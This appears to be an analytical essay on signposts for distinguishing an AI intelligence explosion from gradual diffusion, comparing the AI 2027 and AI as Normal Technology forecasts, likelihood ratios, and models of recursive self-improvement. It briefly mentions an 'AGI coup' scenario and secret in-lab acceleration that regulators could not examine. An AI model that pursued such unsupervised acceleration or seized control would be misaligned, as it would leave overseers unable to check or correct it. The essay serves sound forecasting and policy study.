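# Signposts for telling an AI intelligence explosion from gradual AI diffusion

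## What are the two trajectories, and what does each predict?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress accelerates. AI diffusion is the more familiar process in which people, firms, governments and armed forces adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it. Some of each is already happening. Engineers at the leading AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and customers are still working out how to use the models already on sale. Forecasters disagree about which process will set the pace of the larger changes, and their dates for those changes differ by decades.

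In an *explosion-driven trajectory*, the pace depends on how much AI systems speed up AI research, and the decisive events happen inside a few laboratories over months. In a *diffusion-driven trajectory*, the pace depends on how fast people and institutions adopt AI and reorganise around it, so legislators and managers have far longer to react. A *signpost* is an observation, named in advance, that is more likely under one trajectory than the other. Possible signposts include how fast AI capabilities improve, the share of laboratory research that AI systems do, the gap between a laboratory's private models and the ones it sells, the growth of revenue and business use, and how long governments take to start using a new model.

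The fullest statements of the rival views happened to appear two weeks apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that ends in superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the transformation will take decades.

### The explosion view

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument describes a feedback loop but not how fast it would run. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines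 can design better machines without causing an explosion.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors put dates and numbers on the loop. They follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds its models mainly to be good at AI research. Their main measure is a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. "Algorithms" here includes every method of getting more out of a given amount of computing power, or compute.

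Automated coding raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027 the company has a model almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments are worth running. The multiplier is now 3, and the company keeps the model to itself. In March 2027 it develops the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. In August it develops a system that can do all the cognitive work of AI research. In September the multiplier is about 50, or a year of algorithmic progress every week, and by December the company has a superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

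In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coder, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold. This raises the multiplier on algorithmic progress only to 4, because extra coding runs into diminishing returns and other bottlenecks. Compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so when the multiplier reaches 10 in June, AI progress as a whole runs at only about five times its normal speed.

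The predicted date of the superhuman coder rests partly on a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to METR's figures, as reported in *AI 2027*, the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting shorter, which is far from certain, models could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability. *AI 2027* uses the year its authors considered most likely, though their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

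Alexander also presents the case against his own view in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Scarce compute could slow AI research, while factory construction and regulation slow AI's effect on the economy. AI would then improve and automate more work gradually, over decades. He replies that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and he attributes about half of AI's scaling since 2020 to such gains. This reply holds only if discovering better algorithms doesn't require much more compute. *AI 2027* partly concedes the point, since the company is short of compute for experiments in September of its scenario.

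An intelligence explosion would probably start in software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops: AI that improves AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that uses robots to build more chips. Training a new model takes about three months, while a new chip technology takes many months to reach mass production and a new chip factory takes years to build. The earliest evidence should therefore appear in software research, inside companies that have no duty to disclose it.

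### The diffusion view

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, do not think AI is a small matter. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and they count both of those as normal technologies. Their disagreement with the explosion view is about where the delays lie. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which they adapted from the classic theory of how innovations spread:

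- **Invention** produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns them into products, such as an AI code editor.
- **Adoption** is individuals and firms learning to use the products.
- **Adaptation** is the reorganisation of firms, laws and norms around them.

In a slide deck also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan proposes measuring invention with benchmarks, innovation with studies of how much a tool speeds up its users, adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators. A record result at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next.

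The two authors see more misreading of benchmarks than of any other evidence. A *benchmark* tests AI systems on a fixed set of questions or tasks with a common scoring rule. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but Narayanan observes that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work.

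Turning a capability into a dependable product is slow for a different reason. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length and that Narayanan and Kapoor both checked in draft, compares AlphaZero with Waymo. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of games against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop because the lessons they needed came from real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what a firm knows is secret or unwritten, so no model can train on it. Where new knowledge requires trials on patients or changes to economic policy, society limits how many experiments anyone may run.

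Then people have to use the product, and safety concerns can slow them down. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its own validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Use can also be light where safety is not at stake. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. It sums this up as "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight without changing how they work. But these figures only measure use in 2024 and 2025, and low early use is consistent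 with both fast and slow growth.

Adaptation may take longest. Factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity, and air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks.

They think self-improving AI would not change their forecast much, because the obstacles lie outside the machine and a better design cannot remove them. They also write that a new capability breakthrough should not count against their view, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. This makes their position harder to test than it first looks. *Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies that believers in short timelines might make. One is that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced jobs to change. The other is that a few reckless adopters may outcompete the careful ones. Both replies concern adoption,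 so benchmark scores alone cannot show whether they are right.

### Which writers use which engine

AI-safety writers mostly begin with Good's loop. Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, opens a paper on the returns to "cognitive reinvestment" with Good's passage. Forethought also quotes it, and *AI 2027* is the same argument in the form of a story.

Analysts of national power have reason to start with adoption, since a state benefits from AI only to the extent that its economy and armed forces can use it. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation with roots in defence, ties the rise and fall of nations to how well they harness and manage AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Narayanan and Kapoor name among their influences, studies competition between states through the gap between producing a technology (innovation)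 and getting a whole country to use it (diffusion). *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists slow or inadequate adoption among the causes of economic and military decline.

This is a tendency rather than a rule, because there are large exceptions. Two years after their first paper, Pavel, Ke and colleagues published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), which describes eight futures that assume AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can) and tells policymakers to prepare for its "takeoff". It cites *AI 2027* among its forerunners. It sorts the futures by how centralised AGI development is and by who comes out ahead: the United States, its rivals, neither, or no one because development stops. One future has a coalition of democracies in the lead, another a second cold war,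 and a third an "AGI coup". The paper shows national-security analysts reasoning from an explosion, but it doesn't show that RAND expects one, because they picked high-impact cases rather than likely ones.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the day after AGI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedure. The workshop report that warns about slow adoption also recommends that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years.

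Diffusion also appears in safety writing. One of Forethought's scenarios is gradual because the software and chip-design loops are too weak on their own, so acceleration has to wait for robots and factories. Even in *AI 2027*, the Pentagon is slow to integrate OpenBrain's models in late 2026 because of bureaucracy and procurement rules.

### What the two camps agree on

Later in 2025, members of both teams signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

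The statement's signatories agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Before then, automating one part of AI research shifts the bottleneck to another, so progress speeds up, but not dramatically. The signatories think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems will outscore the best humans on the benchmarks that AI companies were reporting at the time of the statement. They also would not be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

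Both views are consistent with an AI beating a benchmark and with an AI botching a booking, so neither event is a useful signpost. The two camps disagree about the size of the gap between test scores and useful work. *AI 2027* treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the tests measure the job at all.

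Narayanan and Kapoor accept that two observations would count against the diffusion view. According to the statement, if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the view has failed or is no longer useful. If AI achieves recursive self-improvement, automating the research that improves it, they agree that they are more likely to be wrong, though they do not consider it a refutation. They expect strong AGI to need a feedback loop with the real world, which would slow it down, so strong AGI that came straight out of a laboratory would count most against their view.

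The statement sets no equally sharp test for the other side. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, each later than his median when *AI 2027* came out, and thought it more likely than not to arrive within a decade. An uneventful 2029 would therefore count little against their view. Strong AGI in general use would settle the question, but too late to serve as a signpost. The signatories said they were still working on metrics that could distinguish the two futures before then.

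### What each view predicts

Neither camp has published a forecast for all five candidate signposts, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments. This applies especially to both entries on government and to the diffusion view's entry on the gap between internal and released models.

| Candidate signpost | Explosion-driven trajectory | Diffusion-driven trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of capability progress (benchmarks, ECI, time horizons) | Rises steeply once AI does most AI research | May be fast or slow; the effects on society lag either way |
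| AI's share of laboratory research | Climbs towards the whole, and research speeds up with it | Climbs for coding and other well-defined tasks, while remaining bottlenecks limit the overall speed |
| Internal-released gap | Widens as laboratories keep their best models for research | Stays short, because laboratories need customers' money and feedback |
| Revenue and adoption | Grow, but fall ever further behind what the best models can do | User numbers can jump; hours of use, productivity and reorganisation take decades |
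| Government fielding times | Stay long while capability leaps ahead, unless a crisis forces shortcuts | Stay long, and set the pace of military and administrative change |

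## What makes an observation count for one trajectory over the other?

Both trajectories predict that governments will take a long time to field AI, so a slow defence ministry is weak evidence of which one is under way. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence *diagnostic* when it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. His example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause one.

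His remedy is a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst fills it in one row at a time, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Without it, most people pick a favourite explanation and then look for support, which they usually find. Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe the technique as a guard against this confirmation bias.

Heuer's sample table uses invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis equally well, since he might promise restraint and attack anyway, or threaten and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful evidence because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. Company forecasts have the same weakness as Saddam's statement. Asterisk notes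 that major AI companies claim they will automate AI research and achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. They would have commercial reasons to claim this whether or not the feedback loop was working.

The absence of an expected sign can also be evidence. If an army has taken none of the usual steps to ready its forces, it is probably not about to attack, and analysts who warn of attacks keep lists of such steps. But an absence is informative only if the analyst would have noticed the sign had it been there. A laboratory's silence about its internal models is not informative, because outsiders would not necessarily notice advances it kept to itself.

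### Likelihood ratios

For finer judgements, Heuer suggests replacing the table's pluses and minuses with probabilities. The analyst asks how probable the observation would be if each hypothesis were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at even odds between the two trajectories. The probabilities in this table are illustrative and do not come from any forecast.

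| Observation | Probability if explosion-driven | Probability if diffusion-driven | Even odds on an explosion become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow business adoption | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Fast business adoption | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 to 1 |
| Doubled rate of progress not explained by compute | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 to 1 |
| No such doubling | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 to 1 |

Slow adoption lowers the probability of an explosion only from 50% to about 49%. The doubled rate raises it to 78%, and the absence of a doubling lowers it to 27%, so this signpost is informative either way. Fast adoption is unlikely under both hypotheses, but with these numbers it is twice as likely under an explosion as under gradual diffusion, so it changes the probability more than slow adoption does.

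The condition about compute matters because a laboratory could double its rate of progress by buying far more chips, which would be no sign that AI is doing the research. Even with the condition, the 0.2 is open to dispute. A new training method discovered by people could also double the rate of progress for a year. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not count capability breakthroughs against their view, might prefer 0.5, which would lower the ratio to 1.4. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop on the automation of AI research, concludes that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because people with different forecasts also make different assumptions about how AI research works. They can therefore accept the same measurement and still assign it different likelihood ratios.

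### Indicators with a common cause

When two observations are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. The ECI and METR's time horizon are not independent, because both measure the same models, and a model that gets better at programming will usually do better on both. If both started rising twice as fast, and each had a ratio of 3.5 on its own, it would be a mistake to multiply the ratios to get odds of more than 12 to 1.

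The second ratio has to be conditional on the first observation. Once the ECI has started rising twice as fast, the probability that the time horizon does the same might be 0.95 in an explosion and 0.90 without one. The second ratio is then about 1.06, so the second indicator barely changes the combined odds, which are 3.7 to 1.

Forecasters can make this mistake with their own models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo made the estimate in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and revenue. The three answers nearly coincided, and he took this as some reason for extra confidence. But the agreement is much weaker evidence than if three unconnected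 people had reached it from separate evidence, because one person chose the parameters and all three methods use the same model of how compute and research grow. The revenue method also treats revenue as a function of the ECI, since revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views.

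### The trajectories can overlap

The calculation above assumes that exactly one trajectory is real, but AI could speed up AI research enormously while most firms barely use it, or firms could adopt AI quickly while its boost to AI research fades. *Laboratory feedback* is strong if AI's work on AI research makes capabilities improve much faster than they otherwise would. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests measuring adoption by the "diffusion gap", the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them.

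| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak laboratory feedback** | Institutions take decades to use what AI can do, as in *AI as Normal Technology*. | Capabilities improve steadily and customers absorb them almost at once. Revenue soars without an explosion. |
| **Strong laboratory feedback** | Laboratories race ahead while most workplaces look much as before. | Laboratories race ahead and the economy soon changes too, as in the later part of *AI 2027*. |

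When feedback is strong and adoption is slow, progress in the laboratories determines when a dangerous new capability first exists, while adoption determines when wages and productivity change. A single answer to which trajectory the world is on will therefore be wrong about either capabilities or economic effects.

The rate of capability progress, after allowing for compute, separates strong feedback from weak, but not fast adoption from slow. AI's share of laboratory research is also evidence about feedback, but only when combined with how fast that research is going. If AI does 90% of the tasks and research is no faster, the feedback is weak, perhaps because the remaining 10% limits the pace. The gap between laboratories' internal and released models can help separate strong feedback from weak if the observer knows how long laboratories hold their models back.

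Revenue and business use show whether adoption is fast or slow. Government fielding times show this only for the public sector, which may lag even if the rest of the economy adopts AI quickly. An observer therefore needs at least one signpost for feedback and another for adoption to tell which combination of the two is occurring. Slow business adoption barely changed the odds of an explosion because it is evidence about adoption, and an explosion depends on feedback.

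Matching measures to stages, as Narayanan does, gives a similar division. Benchmarks, his measure of invention, bear on laboratory feedback, while surveys and economic indicators bear on adoption. Uplift studies, which measure how much a tool speeds up its users, can bear on either, depending on who takes part. A study of AI researchers is evidence about the feedback loop, while a study of lawyers helps show whether a legal product works.

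### How faster progress widens a gap

Suppose an organisation always uses the model that was the best in existence *d* years ago. The cause could be a laboratory holding its models back or a ministry with slow procurement. If C(*t*) is the capability of the best model at time *t*, the organisation's distance from the frontier is:

gap = C(*t*) − C(*t* − *d*) = *v* × *d*

Here *v* is the average rate of progress over those *d* years. The identity holds for any measure of capability, as long as the gap and the rate use the same units.

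The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts current progress at 15 ECI points a year, so an organisation with a 12-month delay is 15 points behind. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 30 points over the next year. After six months it is 22.5 points, because half of the delay still falls in the slower period. A gap can therefore double without any institution becoming slower or more secretive.

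An unchanged gap can also be misleading. If the rate of progress doubles while the organisation cuts its delay to six months, it is still 15 points behind, and a chart of the gap would show neither change. The same arithmetic applies to gaps between countries. The update reports that Chinese models trail the leading ones by about four months on the ECI, a gap of 5 points at the current rate of progress and 10 points at twice that rate.

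Toner and colleagues expect that faster research may widen the gap between public models and those inside companies. Measured in ECI points, the gap would widen even if companies kept to their present release schedules, because models would improve more during the same delay. This would be evidence of faster progress rather than greater secrecy, though it would still matter to regulators, who would face a more capable system than the one they could examine. Observers can distinguish the two causes by reporting the delay in months separately from the rate of progress.

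### What the grading of AI 2027 can show

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland compared their scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and estimated that progress on their quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven were about compute, so they averaged by category instead. In August 2026 their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as its central figure. Some of the increase may be because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 compute figures.

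How strongly the 75 per cent figure supports the explosion view depends on what the diffusion view would have predicted for the same items. Fast growth in data centres and benchmark scores is compatible with both views. The two camps also agree that AI remains a normal technology until strong AGI. A prediction that both sides would have made has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favours neither view, however exactly it comes true.

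The distinctive prediction in *AI 2027* is that the research multiplier climbs from 3 to about 50 during 2027. Normal progress before then does not imply that climb. The graders calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation slows the scenario's timetable but still assumes the takeoff, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The graders doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

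Other people's forecasts can partly substitute for a rival scenario. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* analyses a survey designed to track something close to the *AI 2027* worldview. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. However, the respondents were not a sample of the diffusion camp, so their errors are not direct evidence against it.

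The worst-scoring item was uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which is also the item that bears most directly on the feedback loop. One critic pointed out that the graders put uplift at only 17% of the forecast, and argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data-centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was a rate of progress and that most of the shortfall came from a change in their starting estimate. The AI Futures Project explained that, after they wrote the scenario, METR published an experiment in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. Because of that result, the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much uplift there had been in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

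Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecasters thought uplift was 1.25 at the start and would reach 1.55, a gain of 0.30. They later decide that it started at 1.00 and has reached 1.30. Uplift has then gained only 0.05 from the old starting point, or 17% of the forecast gain, but the full 0.30 from the new one. The reply is therefore reasonable about the speed of change, but uplift is still lower than forecast, and a feedback loop depends on its level as well as its growth. The level is also hard to measure. Estimates in the August update range from METR's 1.04 to a geometric mean of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and those figures cover only coding.

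Averaging everything into one score hides the gap between revenue and uplift. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, while uplift was far behind the scenario. One would expect strong sales with little uplift if adoption were fast and laboratory feedback weak, but an explosion that is running late could also produce this pattern. A combined score of 65% doesn't help distinguish between the two.

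### Leading and lagging indicators

A *leading indicator* changes before an event, and a *lagging indicator* changes after it. Uplift inside a laboratory should lead, since it has to rise before AI can accelerate research, while productivity statistics lag. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company. Before then, national economic data could look the same as they would if no explosion were coming.

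Earlier lists of warning signs therefore concentrate on what happens before the wider economy changes. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay sceptical of a rapid takeoff, proposes four things to watch:

- how fast capabilities improve compared with spending on research and development;
- whether AI moves from routine coding to work such as designing new training algorithms;
- how far the best models still depend on training data that people produced;
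- whether AI systems become much cheaper to run than human researchers are to employ.

The comparison of progress with spending is the most useful signpost. If progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, that counts against an explosion, since spending must eventually level off. The other three signposts are closer to preconditions for an explosion. According to the essay, higher-level research by AI is necessary for a takeoff but not sufficient. Cheap AI and independence from human data could also appear if AI diffuses gradually, so seeing them would raise the odds of an explosion only a little. Their continued absence would be stronger evidence against one, because an explosion would be hard to sustain without them.

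Toner and colleagues look at broad capability metrics, benchmarks for AI research skills and signs from inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that benchmarks saturate quickly and do not measure how much work companies have automated in practice. It proposes 14 metrics, mostly for companies to collect, including controlled experiments, staff surveys and records of how research is done. These internal measures could give earlier warning than economic statistics, but outsiders would depend on the companies to publish them.

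### Why thresholds should come first

With enough indicators, one of them will usually seem to confirm whatever the observer believes. If someone follows ten independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 65%. Naming the decisive measure and its threshold beforehand removes the temptation to pick whichever one moved.

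It also fixes the baseline, so that supporters and critics of a forecast can't each choose the comparison that suits them. In the AI Futures Project's grading, METR's 80% time horizon for coding was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

The last step of Heuer's procedure is to identify future milestones that would show events taking an unexpected course. According to a comment in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good signpost because it has a date and would count against his own view, but people could argue for years about what "fairly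 general" means. A scorecard titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), after the essay it grades, states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. Some AI developers have also set their own thresholds for the automation of research.

A usable threshold needs a named measure, a level and a period. An example might be ECI growth of 30 points a year, sustained for 12 months, after subtracting the part due to extra compute. Each camp would also write down beforehand how probable it thinks that result is, so that neither could later claim to have expected it. If the level were set at 18 points a year, ordinary variation between model releases could push growth past it. A level of 100 points a year would make a false alarm very unlikely, but the explosion would be well under way by the time the data came in.

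## How strong must the feedback loop be to produce an explosion?

A laboratory whose rate of progress has doubled could keep accelerating, settle at the higher speed or slow down again. The outcome depends on whether the extra research effort from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, models this contest. It assumes that AI already does all AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed. Further progress then has to come from software, which here includes training methods, data and the tools around a model.

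### The simplest case

If a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

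Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop a real system long before that. Progress accelerates if and only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

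Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, the *returns to research* or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, there are twice as many researchers to do it, so:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

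The table applies this formula to a first doubling of 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Total, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | 73 |

On a logarithmic chart, the line for r = 1.5 would bend upwards and the line for r = 0.7 would bend downwards, but the two could be hard to tell apart early on. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. That initial speed-up would happen whether r was above or below 1, so an observer would have to wait and see whether the next few doublings came faster.

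Software progress could be alarming even if it fizzles rather than explodes. With r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare with a year of recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined. The systems making that progress would already be able to do all AI research. A government that needs a year to respond would act only after most of the change had happened.

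### What r might be

Ideas also get harder to find for human researchers, so r can be estimated before AI takes over the research. The estimate is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, though they warn against taking it very seriously.

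Eth and Davidson put more weight on image recognition, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures leave out both entirely new capabilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. Eth and Davidson think that including each of these could as much as double the estimate, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4.

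Eth and Davidson then lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress took place while researchers' computing power was growing. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at r = 2 it takes 71% as long, so the range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. They think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and society doesn't intervene. But the corrections are as large as the gap between the image-recognition estimate and the threshold, and they are based on judgement more than data.

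### Scarce compute and slow training

The objection that scarce compute would slow AI research applies to this model too. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need little compute.

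These workarounds may not be enough. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that past researchers may have been collecting the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, and that this would stop if the scale stayed fixed. Some evidence supports this worry. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that algorithms for initial training have improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They add that the gap may instead be due to developers looking for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have the chips.

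The months needed to train each new model are another bottleneck. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. They argue that if every run is shorter than the last, training time delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

### Growth without a vertical line

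That argument needs training runs to keep getting shorter indefinitely. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many models of the feedback loop assume that AI improves at a rate proportional to its capability raised to some power. If the power is above 1, the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. (The power is not r, although both equal 1 at the dividing line. In the simple model above, r = 1.5 corresponds to a power of about 1.33.)

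Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. The growth rate rises forever, but capability is finite on every date. Someone who saw only those three months of data might wrongly conclude that the curve had a vertical asymptote.

His main objection is that equations that treat improvement as continuous leave out the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop. If every trip takes at least a week, only finitely many trips fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

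Ord illustrates this with an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years. If no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce new chips, there are only four doublings in those four years, and computers become 16 times as fast.

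Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and then level off. This limit makes a mathematical singularity less likely, though he doubts that anyone in the field literally expected one. It does little to support the diffusion view because, as Ord points out, even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

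The generation time would be a useful measurement, and Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report it for both initial training and later reinforcement learning. A generation time that stopped falling would be a sign that acceleration was ending. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way, because the loop may strengthen or weaken later.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

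Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress would keep speeding up even if staff numbers, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output for every 1% change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1. There are three links:

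- **From research effort to better algorithms.** This is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which gives a value of 1.
- **From better algorithms to more capable models.** Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this link has a value of 6.5.
- **From more capable models to research effort.** No one has measured this directly. For the product to exceed 1, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is 0.15.

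They roughly estimate the missing link by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Multiplying the three links gives a loop strength of 0.56.

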